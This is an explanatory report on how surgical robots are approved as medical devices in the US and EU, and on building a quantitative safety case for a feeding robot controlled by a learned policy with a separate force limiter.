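An aspiration sensor is one of the most useful additions to a feeding robot, but a company that adds one may have to run clinical tests and wait for a review that a competitor without the sensor avoids. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by publishing a test for such sensors and requiring manufacturers to state plainly whether each feeding robot can detect choking.

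## Approval of surgical robots as medical devices

A feeding arm may or may not count as a medical device, but a surgical robot always does, so its manufacturer has to give regulators evidence before selling it. Most of the requirements are written for systems in which a surgeon moves the instruments, and some would not cover the main hazards of a learned policy.

### Two routes to the US market

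The FDA has so far put surgical robots in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Most reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the company has to show that its robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety. The FDA cleared the da Vinci robot's force feedback instruments this way in March 2026, after three months, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database.

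A company whose robot has no suitable predicate can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new device type. The FDA identifies the type's risks and sets special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type. Later robots can use the first one as their predicate. If special controls cannot make the type acceptably safe, the device belongs in class III and needs premarket approval, the most demanding route.

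Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the FDA authorized 44 through the equivalence route and five through De Novo. Only 19 had accompanying clinical test data. The equivalence route can spare companies new trials, but small differences can add up over several generations of devices, a problem known as predicate creep. A company might add a feature that moves the camera, then one that holds tissue, and later one that cuts, and each could seem like a small change from the last. The FDA can interrupt this sequence by requiring premarket approval. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), an FDA official, warned manufacturers that a class II device may need this approval once they add autonomy.

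### The OTTAVA decision

OTTAVA, a robot from Johnson & Johnson, has arms built into the operating table, so staff can reposition the patient without detaching the robot. The FDA (2026) granted the company's De Novo request on 21 July 2026, seven months after receiving it, and put the new device type in class II. Trained physicians may use OTTAVA on adults for keyhole surgery in the upper abdomen, including grasping, cutting and sewing tissue. *Johnson & Johnson gets FDA nod for OTTAVA robotic surgical system* (Iversen, 2026) lists ten procedures, including gastric bypass and gallbladder removal.

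The first clinical study covered only gastric bypass. Johnson & Johnson (2026) reported that surgeons completed all 30 operations without switching to another method, and that the study met its main safety and performance goals over 30 days. The study ran at six US sites and had no comparison group, according to The Robot Report. By the earlier formula for clean runs, the true rate of switching could still be as high as 9.5%.

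It is reasonable to extend evidence from gastric bypass to other procedures when a surgeon controls the robot. Gastric bypass tests how well the arms cut and sew, and the surgeon already knows how to do other operations, such as removing a gallbladder. A policy trained only on gastric bypass would not know how to remove a gallbladder.

The FDA's order groups the risks into system faults, infection, reactions to materials, and user errors. It attributes organ damage and burns to system faults or user errors. A learned policy could cause the same injuries without either. For example, it could mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it, even though no part had broken and the surgeon had followed every instruction. The list of risks for such a robot would need a separate entry for wrong decisions by the policy.

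### The special controls applied to a learned policy

The order sets 16 special controls. The last column of the table suggests how each would have to change if a policy moved the instruments.

| Control | Requirement for OTTAVA | Change for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical testing (1) | Injury and conversion rates in representative patients; accurate control of instruments | Also count wrong targets and surgeon takeovers, including in patients with unusual anatomy |
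| Surveillance after sale (2) | Waived because of the clinical data | Hard to waive, because a small trial would miss rare errors |
| Animal tests (3) | Injury at the incisions when the table moves | Add bleeding, breathing and partly hidden anatomy |
| Training (4, 5) | Setup, control and emergencies; sale only to hospitals that provide the training | Add practice in noticing and stopping a wrong motion |
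| Human factors (6) | Correct use and access to the patient in emergencies | Measure how quickly a surgeon takes over after a long uneventful period |
| Labelling (7) | Procedures, trial results and compatible devices | Add the anatomy tested and the policy version |
| Bench tests (8) | Motion accuracy, repeatability and reliability | Add tests of what the policy chooses to do |
| Software (9) | Verification, validation and hazard analysis | Test each version of the policy on tissue |
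| Electrical safety, sterility and materials (10–15) | Standard tests | None |
| Annual report (16) | Complaints, adverse events and smaller changes | Add every retraining and the number of takeovers |

When a surgeon operates OTTAVA, accuracy means that the instrument follows the surgeon's hand. A robot could follow a learned policy's commands to within a tenth of a millimetre and still cut the wrong duct, so the most important evidence would be about which tissue the policy directs the robot to cut. Some policies also vary their path from run to run, so engineers would have to test whether the outcome is repeatable, rather than the path.

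The trial would also have to be much larger. To show that a policy makes fewer than one wrong cut in 1,000 gallbladder removals, a company would need about 3,000 operations without a wrong cut, 100 times as many as in the OTTAVA study. It could collect this evidence safely by having surgeons operate as usual while the software records where it would have cut. This method can test a single choice but not the motions leading up to it, because the recordings don't show what would have happened if the policy had moved the robot.

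Agler's list of risks includes clinicians deferring to a machine even when it is wrong, users losing track of what the device is doing, and the machine carrying out errors before anyone can interrupt it. A usability test in which an alert surgeon performs a short task could miss all three.

A company probably could not use OTTAVA as the predicate for such a robot, because the FDA defines the new device type as one that "enables a qualified user to perform surgical techniques". *Medical robotics* (Yang et al., 2017) expected that the FDA might put some future medical robots in class III. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues) proposes that autonomous systems go through De Novo or premarket approval, with randomised trials, because surgical errors are often irreversible.

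The FDA has not settled its approach to approving surgical robots. In September 2026 it issued a 50-page draft guidance on applications for these devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes the draft as covering motion control, delays, software, clinical data and training. The draft excludes autonomous systems, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, though some of its advice may be relevant to them. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for answers on animal testing and simulation. Both would matter a great deal for a learned policy. The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026.

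### Authorised robots that already act by themselves

Lee and colleagues identified seven robots that automate part of a procedure. The table also includes Maestro, a newer Moon Surgical system that holds the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery.

| Robot | What it does by itself | What guides the motion |
|---|---|---|
| AquaBeam | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet | A treatment map made beforehand |
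| TSolution One | Mills bone for knee and hip surgery | A plan for the patient's anatomy |
| TMINI | Corrects the surgeon's hand movements in knee surgery | A plan based on a CT scan |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa | Positions a needle guide for a prostate biopsy | A biopsy plan that the user can change |
| ARTAS iX | Harvests hair follicles | Images of each follicle |
| CorPath GRX | Makes set movements that help steer devices through blood vessels | Preprogrammed motions |
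| Senhance | Moves the camera | Image analysis and eye tracking |
| Maestro | Moves the camera to follow an instrument | A learned instrument detector |

None of the 49 robots is known to use a learned policy to move an instrument that cuts. The FDA's records mentioned machine learning for only two of them, Senhance and Cirq, where it helped with camera control, measurements and matching the robot's coordinates to the patient. Manufacturers advertised machine learning in three others, including ARTAS iX, but the FDA summaries did not mention it. Hospitals therefore can't always find out from public records what the learned part of a robot does.

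The total has since passed 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Agler's examples from August 2026 include Maestro and software that marks on screen where an instrument left the camera's view. In both, the learned component recognises instruments. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review that found no human trials of surgical policies trained by reinforcement learning.

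### Updating a policy within approved bounds

A company normally has to file a new notification before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, lets the company make certain changes without a new notification. Guzman and colleagues explain that the plan must describe the permitted changes, set out a test protocol with pass marks, and assess the benefits and risks.

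The FDA (2025) authorised such a plan for Maestro. Moon Surgical may retrain the detector to recognise more brands of instrument, and may add cautery hooks to the instruments it recognises. Each update must pass tests equivalent to those for the existing detector. The company tested the existing detector on separate videos that included unfamiliar brands, and required the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy to meet the specification. A company employee installs each update, and users receive a release note.

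Recorded video is a fair test for a detector because the right answer for each frame does not depend on the detector's earlier outputs. Simulator tests by Yee and colleagues showed that recorded video would be a poor test for a motion policy.

A sensible plan for a gallbladder policy would permit retraining on more demonstrations of the same tasks, with the same instruments and the same number of actions between predictions. The new version would then have to perform the tasks on fresh animal tissue, with a separate pass mark for unusual anatomy. Any hard limits beneath the policy would stay the same. Adding an operation, or no longer asking the surgeon to approve each cut, should require a new application.

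The plan would also have to limit repeated attempts. Suppose a version passes if it completes 300 runs without a wrong cut. A version that cuts wrongly in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The FDA could cap the number of attempts or require the company to report every failed one. Each attempt could also need 300 fresh organs, so updates would probably be rare.

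If a policy is built on another company's pretrained model, that company may also change the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper raises this issue and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models. The device manufacturer would still have to prove that its product is safe. The simplest protection is to keep a frozen copy of the model and treat any replacement as a change to the device.

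### IEC 80601-2-77 and the EU Medical Device Regulation

IEC 80601-2-77 is the international safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which includes requirements for developing and testing safety-related software. Neither standard sets a minimum performance level for a learned policy. Manufacturers can describe a robot's autonomy using the four functions from the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, discussed earlier. The consultancy Johner Institute counts even small decisions, such as limiting force, when assessing a medical robot's autonomy.

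The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) does not grade autonomy either, but it puts a therapeutic device in class III, the highest class, if the device has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. A policy that identifies a duct and then cuts it resembles a closed-loop system, but recognising anatomy may not count as diagnosis. A manufacturer should settle the classification with a notified body early, because class III requires more evidence.

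The Regulation also requires manufacturers to design programmable devices for repeatability, reliability and performance, and to follow current good practice in software development, risk management, verification and validation. They must keep collecting safety data after sale, and for devices in class III and the class below it, they must update a safety report at least once a year.

### What injury reports miss

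In the United States, reports of device problems go into an FDA database called MAUDE. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises a count by Alemzadeh and colleagues, who found 10,624 reports from about 1.75 million robotic operations from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths and 1,391 of injuries. From 2007, the average was 83 reported injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations. Broken or burnt instrument fragments that fell into the patient accounted for 14.7% of reports, and software errors for 5%.

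These figures predate most current robots, and use has grown greatly since. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* counts over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. More recent figures from Australia cover only joint replacement. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) found 140 reports between July 2012 and December 2025, including 46 about the ROSA Recon robot and 45 about MAKO. These totals cannot show which robot is safer without the number of operations each performed.

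Adverse event databases such as MAUDE miss many events. Manufacturers and hospitals must report to MAUDE, but doctors and patients report voluntarily, according to *Device Failures and Adverse Events Associated With Rhinolaryngoscopes*. Someone also has to notice the injury and suspect the device. If a bile duct leaks a week after surgery, the hospital may record a surgical complication and never consider the robot.

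A learned policy would make this worse, because a wrong cut leaves no broken part and may look like the supervising surgeon's mistake. A policy can also deteriorate gradually as patients or surgical methods change, with no single event to report. Even a correct report may be hard to find later, because the coding system described in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has one top-level category that covers problems with both ordinary programs and AI.

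At the older US rate, a hospital that performs 500 robotic operations a year would report one injury or death about every two and a half years, so the hospital would need many years to notice a doubling of the rate. Robots could provide better evidence by logging the policy version, every takeover, every stop and the total number of operations. Regulators could then see a rise in takeovers before injuries become common.

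### Would the robot be practising medicine?

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices and state boards license doctors. Lee and colleagues describe a concern that highly autonomous surgical robots might count as practising medicine because they make independent decisions. They see medical practice as more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA, and want these societies to help decide how to evaluate such robots.

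A surgeon who finds severe inflammation or an unexpected tumour has to decide whether to continue, change the operation or stop. Medical training and licensing are meant to ensure sound judgement in situations that nobody can list in advance, whereas a device review covers stated uses. A licensed surgeon is also accountable for the decision and can lose the right to operate.

However, the FDA already regulates devices that make treatment decisions without a doctor present. Agler's examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and heart implants that detect and correct abnormal rhythms. If the law treated a surgical robot's work only as medical practice, the FDA might be unable to regulate the robot, even though it is the agency best placed to demand test results from the manufacturer.

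The comparison with an insulin pump is convincing for a narrow task, such as clipping a duct that the surgeon has identified. It is weaker for a robot that decides how the operation should proceed, because its choices are far more varied than the choice of a dose. The FDA could judge the robot while medical boards hold a named surgeon responsible for using it. That surgeon would need a real chance to prevent mistakes, which is another reason for the robot to wait for approval before each irreversible step.

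## Building a safety case for a learned feeding robot

A safety case for a feeding robot combines evidence such as force readings, clean test runs, user ratings and a proof about the robot's shield into one argument that an outsider can check. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe to use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, after which safety cases were recommended to help prevent a repeat.

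### Claims and what supports them

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, which for a feeding robot might be "This robot is acceptably safe to feed soft food to Ms A, seated upright at home, with a carer in the room." The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. For example, force-gauge readings could support the claim that "the force on her mouth stays below the limit". The argument also relies on assumptions that it doesn't prove, such as that Ms A is sitting upright. If she slides down in her chair, the gauge readings are still correct, but they no longer support the claim.

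Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from the reasons for trusting it. The statement that a limiter stops the arm at 1 newton belongs in the risk argument, and the force gauge's calibration record belongs in a confidence argument. An operational argument covers what must stay true during use, such as a carer testing the limiter every morning. When developers mix these arguments, readers lose sight of the hazards.

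### Published methods

The best-known method for assuring the safety of learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template argument that developers fill in with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a complete published example for the learned pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system. The AMLAS process produces 34 separate items of evidence.

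AMLAS is mainly for networks trained on a fixed set of labelled data, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

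They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, so it passed. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans and suggest that a shield could override unsafe actions.

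The example shows the value of hidden, targeted tests, but its criteria for passing are weak. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a result of 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The requirement also limits the time for every mission, but the team checked only the average. Similarly, a feeding robot could pass a test of average force and still hurt someone on one bite in fifty.

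AMLAS covers only the learned component. For the whole machine, the York group offers SACE, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated in July 2026 in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Its eight stages require developers to define where and with whom the robot will operate, and to argue that it stays safe both inside and outside those conditions. The definition has to be detailed enough to capture differences that affect safety. In one of SACE's examples, the developers of a shuttle bus should list children and adults separately instead of "people". Similarly, "user" is too coarse for a feeding robot if some users wear dentures and others have spasms.

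UL 4600 is a North American standard for safety cases. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics a safety case must address but sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. The lists in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), use road vehicles as their worked example. A feeding robot's developer could use UL 4600 as a checklist, but would have to add everything specific to mouths and swallowing.

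The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address the subject through functional safety, the discipline of making protective functions reliable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It covers AI that performs a safety function, AI that helps design one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI. A follow-up specification, TS 22440, will add requirements, guidance and examples. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

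### An illustrative target

The example below is illustrative, and its failure rates are assumptions rather than measurements of any robot. At 90 bites a day, a robot makes 328,500 transfers to the mouth in ten years. Suppose the company allows one harmful failure in that time. The permitted rate is then

1 / 328,500 ≈ 3 in a million transfers

By the 3/n rule, supporting this rate with 95% confidence would take about 985,000 transfers without a harmful failure, and the count would restart whenever the policy was retrained. One robot would take 30 years to complete that many transfers. Using a thousand robots would shorten this to 11 days, but they would be feeding a thousand people before anyone had shown the robot to be safe.

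The target is also open to challenge. One harmful failure per person every ten years would mean about 100 a year among 1,000 users. AMLAS and SACE both take the acceptable level of risk as given, so the company has to justify it separately, preferably with the people the robot will feed. They may accept one bruised lip in ten years, but probably not one torn palate.

### Splitting the risk between policy and limiter

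Direct testing becomes more practical if two parts have to fail before anyone is hurt. Suppose the learned policy issues a dangerous command, one that would press too hard, once in 1,000 transfers. A separate force limiter stops such commands but fails once in 10,000 times. The chance of harm on a transfer is

P(harm) = P(dangerous command) × P(limiter fails, given a dangerous command)

If the two failures are independent, the second term is simply the limiter's ordinary failure rate:

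1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

This is 30 times better than the target, and engineers can test each part. The policy must complete about 3,000 transfers without a dangerous command. That is 33 days of meals for one user, though the trial should include many users. The limiter can stay on during this trial, as long as each intervention is counted as a dangerous command. The limiter must complete about 30,000 successful presses against a force gauge, the test that takes three and a half days. Each result has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

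AMLAS explicitly allows this division, noting that redundancy from non-learned components may reduce the burden on the learned one. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly recommends limiting the safety claims to the autonomous parts and building in proven technology for robots in nuclear facilities.

The resulting robot combines an unverified policy, which chooses where the fork goes, with a simple, reliably built safety function. The safety function is short, conventional code that caps the arm's speed and position error and triggers a safe response when the measured force passes the limit. It should run on its own processor so that a crash in the policy's software cannot disable it.

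The force limit depends on the other caps because no limiter reacts instantly. At the stiff setting used earlier, with the target still advancing at 5 centimetres a second, the force would rise by another 10 newtons if the limiter took a tenth of a second to act.

The arm's response to an alarm also has to be safe. Freezing is dangerous when the fork is between someone's teeth. A response that depends on whether the fork is in the mouth may need a learned classifier, which would then become part of the safety function. Making the arm yield is a reasonable default because it reduces the force in both cases. A test of the limiter should therefore count a late or stiff response as a failure, even if the alarm worked.

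### When one cause defeats both parts

The figure of 1 in 10 million depends on independence. Suppose a share β of dangerous commands comes from a cause that also disables the limiter, which engineers call a common cause. With p for the policy's rate of dangerous commands and q for the limiter's ordinary failure rate, the rate of harm becomes

p × [β + (1 − β)q]

| Dangerous commands whose cause also disables the limiter | Harmful failures per million transfers | Expected in ten years, per user |
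|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 33 |

If 3 in 1,000 dangerous commands have a cause that also makes the limiter fail, those cases alone use up the whole allowance. Making the limiter itself ten times more reliable would then barely change the result.

Directly testing for independence brings back the original problem of needing too many transfers. To show that the limiter fails in at most 0.3% of dangerous commands, engineers would need to see it handle about 1,000 of them without a failure. If the policy produces one dangerous command per 1,000 transfers, that would take about a million transfers. Engineers instead have to look for common causes of failure in the design, remove those they can, and deliberately trigger the rest to test the limiter.

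A shared force sensor is one example. Suppose the policy uses the sensor to detect when the fork has touched the mouth, and the limiter uses it to detect excessive force. If the sensor reads 2 newtons too low, the policy detects no contact and keeps pushing, and a limiter set to 1 newton acts only when the actual force reaches 3 newtons. A missing reading can be worse. In the caregiving system of Wu and colleagues, the software fills in zeros when force readings are unavailable. A limiter using the same data would respond to a disconnected sensor as if the fork were touching nothing.

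The watchdog in Nanavati and colleagues' robot would catch a disconnected sensor, but it might miss one that was sending plausible but wrong readings. SACE suggests the prompt "erroneous but credible" to help engineers find such faults. But it also says a runtime monitor should be independent of the components it monitors "but may take the same inputs". Such a monitor can catch a policy that responds badly to good data, but the force limiter in this example also needs something else to check the sensor.

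Cameras raise the same problem. Wu and colleagues enforce fixed safety rules, such as a minimum distance from a person, alongside preferences generated by a language model. The rules and the preferences both depend on a single map of the scene built from camera images. If the map places someone's head 5 centimetres from its true position, the planned path and the safety check are both wrong by the same 5 centimetres.

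A common cause can also lie in the settings. Suppose a technician sets the force limit for a typical user, but Ms A has a mouth ulcer that makes even that force harmful. The limiter then passes every gauge test but doesn't protect her. Her risk is the policy's full rate of 1 in 1,000, or about one harmful press every 11 days. If the ulcer also makes her flinch, the policy may issue dangerous commands more often for her than for the people in the trial.

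A second limiter of the same design would not help because, as SACE points out, identical components fail in the same way when they receive the same inputs. A different method helps more, such as the cap on position error, which needs no force sensor. The cap still relies on correct position readings and stiffness, so engineers should test it with faults in both. A therapist could choose the limit with the user, and a second person could check it before the first meal.

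### The claims that still rest on the learned part

The limiter supports only some of the claims that Ms A's safety case needs.

| Claim | Main support | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The force on her mouth stays within the limit | Conventional limiter | Shared sensor, wrong limit |
| The arm stays below a set speed | Conventional speed cap | Faulty position sensor |
| The fork stays away from her eyes | Learned face detection | Poor light, sudden head movement |
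| The food is safe for her to swallow | Carer's preparation, learned food recognition | Wrong plate, oversized piece |
| Each bite comes at a safe moment | Learned timing, user's signal | Unfinished swallow, misread gesture |
| Someone responds if she chokes | Carer in the room | Distraction, silent aspiration |

If the policy offers a bite at the wrong moment once in 1,000 transfers, it does so about 330 times in ten years, and the force limiter prevents none of these errors. Nobody knows how many would lead to choking. If a carer catches nine out of ten, about 33 remain. AMLAS allows developers to take human oversight into account but requires them to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

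Simpler parts of the system can support some of these claims in place of the learned policy. A timer could prevent the arm from offering a bite within, say, 30 seconds of the last one. This would limit the pace whatever the policy did, though the timer could not detect whether Ms A had swallowed. A carer could cut the food into small pieces before the meal, so the robot would not have to judge their size. The company could also narrow the top claim to exclude people with swallowing disorders, but this would leave out many of the people who need help to eat.

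The rest of the safety case needs direct evidence about the learned components, with a separate failure rate for each hazard. The 1 in 10 million figure covers only excessive force, so the company should not apply it to the whole robot.

### The objection from confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a robot is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known critique of safety cases is Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins lists this confirmation bias among the problems Leveson identifies, and adds that companies may write the case after the design is finished or treat it as paperwork. Leveson's criticisms echo the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

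Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible but reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) favoured required procedures, arguing that they avoid the bias because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. Ladkin (2014) asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft on the regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from the same bias. Leveson's argument is strong where a good procedure exists, but there is no agreed test procedure for a learned feeding policy. Even with a procedure, someone would have to judge whether a cough after a bite counts as a failure.

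The main reply is to search for counter-evidence while building the safety case. Hawkins asks developers to challenge every level of the argument as they write it, and to answer each serious challenge with a rebuttal, a design change, further evidence, an operational measure or monitoring. In his insulin pump example, the hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that the pump's materials can also cause allergic reactions, so the developers add this hazard to the log and the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a stronger exercise, in which someone writes a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

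A countercase for the feeding robot would start from the claim that the robot will injure Ms A. Its author would look for a shared sensor, a limit copied from another user, or a meal at which the carer left the room. The company should give this job to someone who gains nothing from the launch, since self-criticism can also become a formality. It should also set the pass marks and define what counts as a failure before testing begins.

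A precise number can make the case look finished, which encourages the bias. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case cannot be reduced to a single measurement and should also reflect the evidence against the case and the remaining doubts. In this example, the most important doubt is β, which the tests that produced the figure of 1 in 10 million did not measure.
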